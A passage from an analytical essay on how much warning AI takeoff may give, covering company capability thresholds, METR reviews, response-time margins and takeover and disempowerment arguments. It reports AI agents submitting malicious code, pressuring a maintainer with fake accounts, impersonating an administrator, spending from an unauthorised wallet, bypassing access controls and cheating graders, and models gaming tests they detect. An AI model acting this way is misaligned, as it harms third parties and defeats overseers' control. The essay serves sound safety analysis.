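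The same could happen among researchers or officials who are waiting for others to express alarm. Evidence of danger could build up for years without a visible response, until a slightly stronger sign, or one more person willing to speak, led many people to voice their concern at once. Even if AI capability improved gradually, then, expressed concern might not rise gradually with it, and silence would be weak evidence that nobody was worried.

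### Whether people stop noticing gradual change

Many people expect gradual improvement in AI to give good warning because there is plenty of time to notice it. Others reply that people get used to anything that changes slowly, an idea climate researchers have tested with data.

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Frances Moore and colleagues, 2019) compared local temperatures with more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People wrote more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season, but soon stopped remarking on them if the same temperatures kept returning. Their idea of normal weather seemed to come from what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier. If that baseline keeps shifting this quickly, people would hardly ever notice the warming expected over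 this century as unusual.

Posts written in extreme temperatures, however, remained just as negative in tone after people had stopped mentioning the weather. Public discussion is therefore a poor guide to whether a change affects people.

The United States warms by a tenth or two of a degree in five years, too little to notice amid ordinary day-to-day differences in temperature. On METR's measure, the length of task that AI can handle has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, a more than 300-fold increase in three years. Anybody who judged AI by what it could do three years ago would be astonished every day. If people's expectations of AI adjust at the same speed as their expectations of weather, they should overlook gradual change only when it is slow, and a smooth but fast takeoff would be hard to miss.

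But nobody has shown that expectations about AI adjust at the same speed as expectations about the weather. People feel the weather every day, while most of them encounter AI through a few products, and someone who has used a new model for a month may already find it ordinary. The AI milestones that passed without much alarm suggest that expectations of AI can adjust in much less than two years.

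How the data are presented also matters. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Grace Liu and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a town's winter temperatures over many years and others a record of whether its lake had frozen each winter. Both records reflected the same warming, but people who saw the lake record judged the impact of climate change to be greater, by 0.4 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time.

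Follow-up experiments suggested that this is because a run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones looks like a sudden shift, even when the temperature has risen steadily. All-or-nothing tests of AI also make steady progress look sudden, which makes them poor measures of the shape of progress but can make them better at getting attention. The effect on participants was modest, though, and they were only rating a graph, not being asked to give anything up.

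### Drawing the line in advance

A company or government can use the same effect deliberately by setting a warning threshold. It picks a level of capability or acceleration before AI gets there and says what it will do when the level is reached. Progress may be smooth, but whether it has reached that level is a yes-or-no question, at least in principle.

Thresholds could also help with the fourth condition. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because adults have drilled them since childhood, and suggested that practice might matter more than clear evidence. If everyone has agreed beforehand to strengthen security after a certain result, the person who then asks for it is following the plan rather than panicking.

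Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the threshold that has come closest to a real test. It concerns AI that automates research, and in the version in force since July 2026 there are two ways to meet it. Models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Otherwise there has to be "dramatic acceleration", which requires three things:

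1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate that it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and at twice the fastest rate that it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
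3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose computing power normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9, so the company would have to achieve an 81-fold gain in one year.

Anthropic notes that this is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) gives a rough estimate of the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, so they might have to work four to nine times as fast to improve algorithms that quickly. Faster research also uses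 up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that sustaining the pace would take about a tenfold speedup. These estimates are all uncertain, but a company may reach a threshold labelled "double" only after AI has transformed its research.

### How Anthropic's threshold worked in practice

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI progress at the company had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls the "early warning threshold". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and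 at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

The company's public position then changed quickly. Zinner traces it through three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might notice a significant acceleration only after the event |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
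| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

Cotra had reached the same conclusion on 6 November, after reading METR's public report on the acceleration up to October. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the redacted evidence. She called the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. That is compatible with the announcement a day later, which concerned the company's overall course rather than a single model.

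The threshold worked in one respect, because Anthropic announced before any catastrophe that it had been met. Without the words "or expect", the company would have had to wait for new models to prove the trend, and by then the research behind them would have been finished. But these three months also show how hard it is to use such a threshold.

### Vague words and wide margins

The wording leaves a lot of room for judgement. As an invented example, suppose a company would expect its models to gain 16 points a year on a capability index without help from AI, but they once gained 20 points a year over three generations. Progress of 35 points a year is more than double the first rate but less than double the second, so it does not meet the threshold. If someone decides that AI had already contributed significantly to progress in the 20-point period, that period no longer counts as a baseline,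 and 35 points a year meets the threshold.

In August Anthropic was fairly confident that its speedup in 2025 had come mainly from causes other than AI. If so, the fast months of late 2025 might belong in the baseline, which would make doubling it harder. The words "plausible", "substantially" and "significant" also need interpretation. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed, which is understandable given how hard Kinniment and colleagues found it to measure the abilities that matter for AI research.

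Exact wording would not remove the statistical problem. METR estimated overall that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. The line is at 2, so the true figure could easily be on either side. The July figure of 1.97 has the same problem on a smaller scale. With a baseline of 16 points a year, it would mean a gain of 31.5 points instead of the required 32. The margin of error for a single model's score on Epoch's similar index can be several times that difference.

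The threshold was meant to prevent arguments about a smooth curve, but it has led to an argument over a difference of a few hundredths. A sensible company would treat 1.97 and 2 the same. It could start some precautions at a best estimate of 1.5 and add others at 2, or act as soon as there was a one-in-four chance that the line had been crossed. Anthropic considers a similar approach, in which earlier thresholds that are easier to measure might trigger milder versions of its measures.

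### A judge with an interest

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the threshold, and it was preparing to sell shares while it decided. Announcing that it had met the threshold could put investors off by drawing attention to risk, or impress them by showing that its AI was unusually good at improving itself, so it isn't obvious which answer the company should have preferred. Outsiders still have no easy way to tell whether either motive affected the result.

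Outside review helps only partly. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February report so weak that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. Anthropic redacted material from METR's work, including the forecasts of future models that would help readers check November's announcement.

The terms of these reviews vary. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. It did neither, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

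In fairness, Anthropic invited METR in, gave it unusual access and then announced a result it could have kept disputing. But it did so in an amended prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors' lawyers read prospectuses closely, but a prospectus is a strange way to reach officials or the public.

The company also decides what happens when a model crosses the line. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic would stop training at a certain level of capability unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. In February 2026 the company replaced this rule with more flexible plans, arguing that a pause by one developer could let the least careful ones set the pace of development. An Anthropic employee pointed out in *Responsible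 Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, and had said that it might do so if rivals did not make similar ones.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the current policy commits Anthropic to pursue certain goals from its public safety roadmap once the threshold for automated research is met. These include ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. These measures are serious, but none is a pause. The collective-action argument also has force. Still, setting a threshold early makes action acceptable only if people expect the plan to still be in place when AI reaches the threshold, and Anthropic's plan became weaker as AI approached it.

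### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading companies have drawn their lines in different places. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its version of September 2025, both cover AI that speeds up AI research:

| Company | Acceleration that meets the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice as fast, with a plausible link to automated research | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without significant AI help |
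| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A whole generation of improvement in a fifth of the time, kept up for several months | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates |

A company whose progress had tripled would have passed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind would have to decide what "substantially" means. OpenAI's fixed comparison year prevents later arguments about which months belong in the baseline. It would also be easier to tell whether a company had crossed OpenAI's threshold, since measurement error is unlikely to make a fivefold acceleration look like none. But the warning would come much later. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, for models that help each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. At the higher, critical threshold, its framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has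 specified adequate safeguards, which is a stronger response than Anthropic now promises.

### Warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event that stops short of catastrophe. It may persuade people who weren't persuaded by measurements. It only has to show that a danger people had doubted is real, whereas a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense has to show that AGI is near.

The most discussed recent example happened in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were switched off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

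The incident clearly met the condition of coming before serious harm. It also reached people who could act, because a government institute ran the test and then published an account of it. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts the incident among three major ones in which AI agents got out of their test environments. In another, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, in some cases under a name made to look like an administrator's. By contrast, OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it told anyone, so during that time nobody outside the company could take it as a warning.

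The meaning of the July incident was less clear. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it treats software as a person and obscures the issues that matter. The test could also be to blame, since the institute had switched off the safeguards and left internet access on. The model may have treated the software project as part of an exercise.

The institute tested that possibility by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This makes the innocent explanation much less convincing. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that month. Careful follow-up like the institute's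 may do more to meet the third condition than the event itself, but it took three months.

It is harder to say whether the July incident made action more acceptable. By early September, worried researchers were calling for AI development to slow down, and Moody connects their calls with the recent incidents. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a researcher who had just left Anthropic said that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Their statements may have made it easier for others to act, as two people standing up might in a smoke-filled room. But researchers had resigned over safety before, and the acceleration of AI gave them other reasons for alarm, so the incident may have contributed little.

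Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute ran the scenario on them, as one would hope after a warning. Their output also mentioned more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over from tests to real work. If so, the next test of this kind will overstate how much the danger has fallen.

Warning shots come from systems capable enough to do something alarming but not capable enough to hide it. Gradual improvement should produce many of them, while a large jump in capability could produce none. But people could get used to a long series of minor AI incidents, as they did with hot summers and as NASA did with damaged seals on the space shuttle before the Challenger disaster.

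## How much time a warning leaves

A warning is useless if it comes too late to act on, even if everyone believes it. Response time, the time from a sign appearing to a countermeasure taking effect, has three stages. The first is detection, when someone who can act learns of the sign and recognises it. The second is deciding what to do, and the third is implementation, which ends only when the measure works. If a company decides in March to protect its models against theft and finishes in September, the models can still be stolen in the months between.

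### The margin a threshold needs

AI keeps improving through all three stages, so a warning threshold has to be below the dangerous level of capability by at least the amount AI improves during the response.

Suppose detection takes four months, the decision two and implementation six, for a total of twelve months. If AI improves at its historical pace, the margin has to cover one year of progress. At twice that pace, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, it has to cover two years of progress at the historical pace, or 32 points on Anthropic's capability index. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, the right margin would be 1.3 to 3 years of progress at the historical pace.

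A rising pace requires much more. If the pace starts at twice the old one and doubles every six months, it is 2 × 4^t times the old pace after t years. Adding up the progress over a response of T years gives:

margin = 2 × (4^T − 1) / ln 4

For a twelve-month response, that is 6 / 1.386, or about 4.3 years of progress at the old pace. The same formula gives the last column of this table, where all margins are in years of old-pace progress:

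| Response time | Old pace | Twice the old pace | Twice the old pace, doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 1 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 24 months | 2 | 4 | 21.6 |

Halving the response time from twelve months to six halves the margin when progress is steady, but cuts it by two thirds when progress accelerates like this, because most of the progress comes at the end. Even shortening the response from twelve months to ten, at any stage, reduces the margin from 4.3 years to 3.1. The figure of 21.6 is doubtful because it requires progress to reach 32 times its old pace, which a shortage of chips might well prevent.

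Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, which makes it hard to set a threshold in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that experts put the dangerous level somewhere between 190 and 220 points on Anthropic's index. A cautious developer would subtract its safety margin from 190. A 32-point margin puts the threshold at 158, which Claude Mythos Preview passed in April 2026. The 69-point margin needed in the accelerating case puts it at 121, which Anthropic's models probably passed in early 2024. Hardly anyone would have agreed to drastic measures then, so a threshold early enough to be safe may be too early for people to take seriously.

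A margin can also absorb a small jump. Mythos Preview put Anthropic about four months ahead of its trend, so a developer who expected another such jump could add four months to the margin. But no margin is enough for a jump without precursors, in which a new method takes AI from well below the threshold to beyond the dangerous level in one step. The models before the jump would give no sign of what the next one could do, so only precautions already in place would help.

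### How long responses take

Detection alone often took months in 2026, at least for outsiders. Anthropic's August risk report described its models as of 15 July. The company published it on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), which adds that these reports come out every three to six months. Mowshowitz said that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report covered. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made more progress in that time than it used to make in seven months.

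Other reviews were also slow. Jurkovic and colleagues published a lighter review of another section 97 days after the same date, and METR published its review of the February report on 8 May. If a model had crossed the threshold on 16 July, one day too late for the August report, outsiders could have waited almost ten months for a review. With six months between reports, the next one would have appeared in mid-February, and an equally slow outside review would have followed in early May.

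In practice the news came out sooner, because Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold. The company also has its own data from the start, but understanding them takes time, and METR's team needed eleven weeks even with access. Detection may get slower if, as Kinniment and colleagues found, the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Companies can also take months to notice what their own models have done. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that by mid-October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents of its models doing things nobody had authorised. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. On 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Its written reasoning mentioned the question of permission and then described the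 money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI had this record from the day of the payment but did not discover the incident until September.

Decisions vary even more. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Only a day later it announced that it was pausing the training of its most advanced models, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026).

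Governments can sometimes act quickly too. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess it. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. But these measures only limited who could use the models outside the companies. They would not slow down a company using its best model for AI research, which is the use that matters most in an intelligence explosion.

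Legislation is much slower. US senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced an AI bill in November 2023. According to *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), Klobuchar said in July 2026 that they would advance a bill, apparently the same one, "immediately" after the August recess. The decision stage was still unfinished after those 32 months. On METR's trend since 2023, the length of tasks AI can handle grew more than 150-fold in that time.

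Implementation times for AI are the hardest to estimate, because some of the most important countermeasures still need research that nobody has done. The effort to protect the ozone layer gives some idea of how long an international measure can take. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and rich countries had stopped producing most of the chemicals responsible by 1996. Implementation took about nine years, even though the protocol is one of the most successful environmental treaties. Twelve months may be a reasonable guess for a single company's response, but it is very optimistic for anything that needs a treaty.

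### From automated research to top-expert AI

The time a warning leaves depends a lot on how long AI takes to go from taking over AI research to beating the best human experts at nearly everything. Progress could be fastest during that period, and people would be doing the least of the research.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. Their interval begins with a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would value so highly that it would rather fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world but no AI. It ends with AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters think the first will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that the second will arrive before 2028.

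Neither the superhuman AI researcher nor top-expert AI existed when the forecast was published, so if top-expert AI arrives before 2028, the interval between them will be less than fourteen months. These figures therefore imply at least a 35 to 65 percent chance of an interval that short. One of the forecasters' calculations has the superhuman AI researcher arriving in July or September 2027. If top-expert AI then followed before the end of the year, the interval would be less than six months, and a twelve-month response that began when the superhuman AI researcher arrived would finish well after top-expert AI did.

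The dates come from several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the July or September date, extending the share of research that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their own speedup gives mid-2028. These methods draw on much of the same evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. They also mostly predict when the interval will begin. The estimate of how long it will last comes mainly from a larger model of how automation changes the pace of research.

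That model had just made a bad prediction. METR's estimates imply that AI is multiplying Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. The authors responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimates. This is reasonable if the equations are right and only the inputs were wrong, but it can't fix wrong equations, and they say they reached no strong conclusions about what had failed. They therefore have a stronger case for an early start than for a short interval.

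The same group had forecast slower progress nine months before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with their scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Measured progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to lengthen it, not counting any help from AI. A twelve-month response might just fit into that interval. By July, however, new data had raised their estimate of the pace from 65 percent to about 75 percent.

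Tom Davidson's view lies between the two. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made the first link look much stronger to him, because AI's contribution to research had grown quickly while capability scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress.

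Davidson changed his mind less about the second link. Anthropic's pace doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps. But a shortage of computing power could limit progress to several times today's pace. He thinks the question of an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

Even a limit of that kind might not leave much time. Suppose the interval requires as much progress as AI used to make in five years, and computing power limits AI to three times today's pace, or about six times the earlier pace. AI would then make that progress in about ten months, before a twelve-month response could be finished.

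Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that a good plan has to work both on the fast forecasts and if AI takes longer. He reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for years that progress would be smooth, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano evidently does not think smooth progress guarantees much time.

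### Getting it right the first time

The most important dangerous level is the point of no return, which Mowshowitz distinguishes from the points when AI takes over AI research and when an AI takeover becomes visible. People could pass the point of no return without noticing, because an AI that nobody could stop any more would have no need to announce it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that even a smooth path has a sharp before and after. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

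1. As long as AI cannot overpower humanity, people can survive their mistakes and learn from them.
2. Once AI can overpower humanity, a serious mistake about what it will do could kill everyone.
3. Developers can try out their safety methods only on AI of the first kind.
4. The methods must therefore work the first time on AI of the second kind.

None of this requires a sudden jump in capability. If AI improved by the same tiny amount every week, there would still be a first week in which it was able to win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to building space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but can't go and repair after launch. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another expected metric ones, a mistake that would have been easy to fix before launch.

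Critics reply that on a smooth path, the first AI able to overpower us will closely resemble one that was almost able to. Developers will have studied that predecessor and the ones before it. If a safety method has worked on twenty models in a row, each slightly more capable than the last, it will probably work on the twenty-first.

The strength of this reply depends partly on how fast progress is. If a company trains a new model every two months, then at the old pace each model is two months of progress ahead of its predecessor. At eight times that pace, each model is ahead by what used to be sixteen months of progress. The predecessor is then no longer very close to the new model, even though there was no sudden jump.

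A close predecessor can also be misleading. In the 1920s and 1930s, engineers built suspension bridges with increasingly slender decks, and most held up well. Then in 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted itself apart in a moderate wind, because its deck was slender enough for a kind of motion that had hardly mattered in heavier bridges. With AI, the corresponding change would come when a model that has behaved well gets its first chance to misbehave successfully, as Yudkowsky warned. Evaluators can stage situations in which a model seems to have such a chance, but this works less well if the model can tell it is being tested.

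OpenAI's incidents show how training earlier models can make matters worse. In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The automated grader marked some of the model's responses as correct. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who points out that a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading. A developer that corrects only the failures it notices could still end up with models whose failures are harder to detect.

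Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, which check whether a model's aims match what its developers intended. Good results would also leave the risk uncertain because, as Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game these tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months.

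Still, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a sharper line than they need to between the time before AI can overpower humanity and the time after. That ability probably comes in degrees. One model might have a 1 percent chance of succeeding if it tried, and a later one 30 percent. Some models might try too early and fail, which would give people a very clear warning. If each of ten successive models had an independent 10 percent chance of making a premature attempt, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one did. A model that was good at judging its chances would wait, but the models in OpenAI's incidents were not especially careful, since they left a written record of their doubts.

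Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no test can fully reproduce the situation that matters. Earlier models could still teach us a lot if progress were slow enough for developers to study each one properly, and if they noticed failures in days instead of months.

### Losing control without a decisive moment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how people could lose control even if no AI tried to seize it. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came with them.

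Losses in one area can then lead to losses in another. A company that no longer needs many workers can use its profits to lobby for laws that suit it, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each step may make sense for whoever takes it, because a company that keeps people in charge of slow decisions could lose business to one that doesn't.

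The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. These weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kulveit's group argues that even this final shock isn't necessary, since people's influence could dwindle gradually.

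Thresholds for AI capability might miss both kinds of gradual loss, because they measure the AI and not what society has handed over to it. But there could still be a point of no return. Suppose people lose a tenth of their remaining influence every year and need at least half of what they started with to reverse the process. They have 53 percent left after six years and 48 percent after seven, so their last chance comes during the seventh year, which looks much like the sixth. If reversing the process takes three years, and they keep losing influence in the meantime, they have to start while they still have about 70 percent. Mowshowitz similarly writes that people will probably lose the ability to change course gradually, but that it is still useful to speak of a point of no return.

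There are good reasons to doubt this outcome. People could own the AI companies, or tax them and share the proceeds, and they could resist further losses of influence as long as they could still vote. If AI did what people asked, it could also help them spot the problem and work out what to do. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that competition would discourage any one company or country from acting alone. Their argument seems plausible over decades but less so over a few months, because institutions rarely hand over their functions that fast. A slow takeoff would therefore give people more time to prevent a sudden takeover, but also more time to gradually give away their influence.

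### Opportunities that close early

Some measures have to take effect long before the point of no return. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI able to speed up research will produce perhaps a century of technological progress in a few years. People would face a series of decisions that are hard to reverse, including ones about new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. If the twentieth century had moved ten times as fast, eight months would have passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bombing of Hiroshima, instead of more than six years.

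MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't always concentrate on making superintelligence safe and leave the other problems to it, because some of those problems will arise before superintelligence does, and some opportunities to deal with them will have passed by the time it arrives.

An agreement between countries to share the benefits of AI is probably easier to reach while nobody knows which country will be ahead, since each has reason to protect itself in case it falls behind. Once one country has a clear lead, it has less to gain by signing. Superintelligence might write a better agreement later, but the leading country could still refuse to sign it.

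Security may be another example. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a superhuman AI researcher is trained in the near future, China will probably be able to steal its training method, and perhaps the model itself. A company that improved its security a year later could not take back what had already been stolen.

Each countermeasure therefore has its own deadline, which may be much earlier than the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is three years away, but in eighteen months countries will no longer be willing to make an agreement. If an agreement takes twelve months to negotiate, they have to start within six months. They would have two years to start if the arrival of superintelligence were the only deadline.

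## What to do under each path

Nobody knows which path AI will take, so any plan for superintelligence depends partly on a guess about how much warning people will get. Some people want to keep releasing AI in small steps, others want to slow down before AI takes over its own development, and others want to stop now. Some would wait for clearer evidence, and some would make society better able to withstand shocks of any kind.

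### Releasing AI step by step

OpenAI has long preferred to release each new model rather than save up its progress for one big launch. This lets people get used to AI gradually, find out what goes wrong and adjust before the next model arrives. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave an optimistic version of this view in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" but expected people to adapt easily, because exponential growth is a smooth curve that looks steep ahead and flat behind.

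The strategy assumes a smooth path that people can keep slow. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post by two outsiders who did not fully accept OpenAI's case, sets it out as charitably as they could:

1. A slow, smooth takeoff is safer than a fast or sudden one, because regulation can keep up and each model can help to make the next one safe.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow and smooth if it starts soon.
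3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and governments mostly respond to things that already exist.
4. So it is worth reaching takeoff sooner in order to have longer inside it.

Premise 2 relies on avoiding an overhang. If companies already use nearly all the computing power they can get, nobody can suddenly use a thousand times more, but that jump becomes possible if they hold back for ten years while chips get cheaper. The post adds that companies could coordinate more easily while only a few were at the frontier, all of them Western and most worried about safety. This point is now dated because Chinese developers follow closely.

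Two comments on the post give rough numbers for premise 3. The first is a guess that a pause would gain six months now but lose three later, because chips would keep improving while work on algorithms stopped. The second is a guess that time during takeoff is worth ten times as much to alignment research as time beforehand. If both are right, a pause before takeoff would gain the equivalent of 6 months of pre-takeoff research time and lose the equivalent of 30. It would be a net gain only if the later months were worth less than twice as much as the earlier ones.

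The most damaging comment on the post is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Its speed depends mostly on the technology, and a company's main power is to make it happen sooner. If the returns to research turn out to be high, a company that hurried will have caused a takeoff that is both early and fast, which is the worst combination. A defender answers that hurrying is still a good bet, because it might raise humanity's chance of survival from 5 to 50 percent if overhang matters and alignment is only moderately hard, but might lower it from 1 percent to zero if takeoff is fast and alignment is very hard.

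The bet looks easy with those figures because they leave people almost nothing to lose in the bad world. If extra years of preparation could raise the chance of survival there to 40 percent, hurrying would gain 45 percentage points in one world and lose 40 in the other, which is close to an even bet.

The strategy has also created its own overhang, because selling each model as it came out helped pay for a large stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that a single leading developer already has enough chips to run millions of expert-level AI researchers. Many of those chips now serve customers, but the company could switch them to research.

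OpenAI can fairly reply that slowing down was always part of the plan. According to the post, leading companies would coordinate and slow down once tests revealed dangerous abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reports. If time is more valuable during takeoff than before it, and takeoff has started, then the 2023 argument for hurrying now supports slowing down.

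### Christiano's one chance in three

Paul Christiano was for years the leading defender of a smooth path. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that by September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nothing slows development. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in the same year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and well above 10 percent if developers went at full speed.

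He can hold this view, which sounds like Yudkowsky's, without giving up his old claim that worse versions of powerful AI come before better ones and that AI's help with research grows by degrees. Neither part of that claim implies that the process takes long. In his 2021 example, AI's help doubles the speed of the field, the next doubling takes six months, and the one after that takes three. If each further doubling took half as long as the last, all the doublings after the first would take twelve months in total. METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. If that is the first doubling, and the second takes six months from October 2026, when METR's study ended, then the second would come in April 2027, the third in July, and the rest by October.

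That illustrates how a path without a single jump can reach superintelligence within a year, but it is not a forecast, because METR measured one company on well-specified tasks and real progress has limits. Christiano has changed his mind about when extremely powerful AI will arrive far more than about the shape of the path to it. In 2023 he gave it only about a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030.

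He also said in the interview that there is "very little chance" of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, takes this to mean that such a fast change would be rough even if everything went as well as possible. "Smooth" here refers to how society copes, while the old debate was about whether AI's abilities would grow gradually or suddenly.

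Christiano's 2018 test defines takeoff speed by world output. The world economy has not recently doubled in four years, so superintelligence in 2027 would probably count as a fast takeoff by that test, unless economic growth lagged years behind AI ability. But he had already given fast takeoff a 40 to 50 percent chance.

### Slowing down before the feedback loop closes

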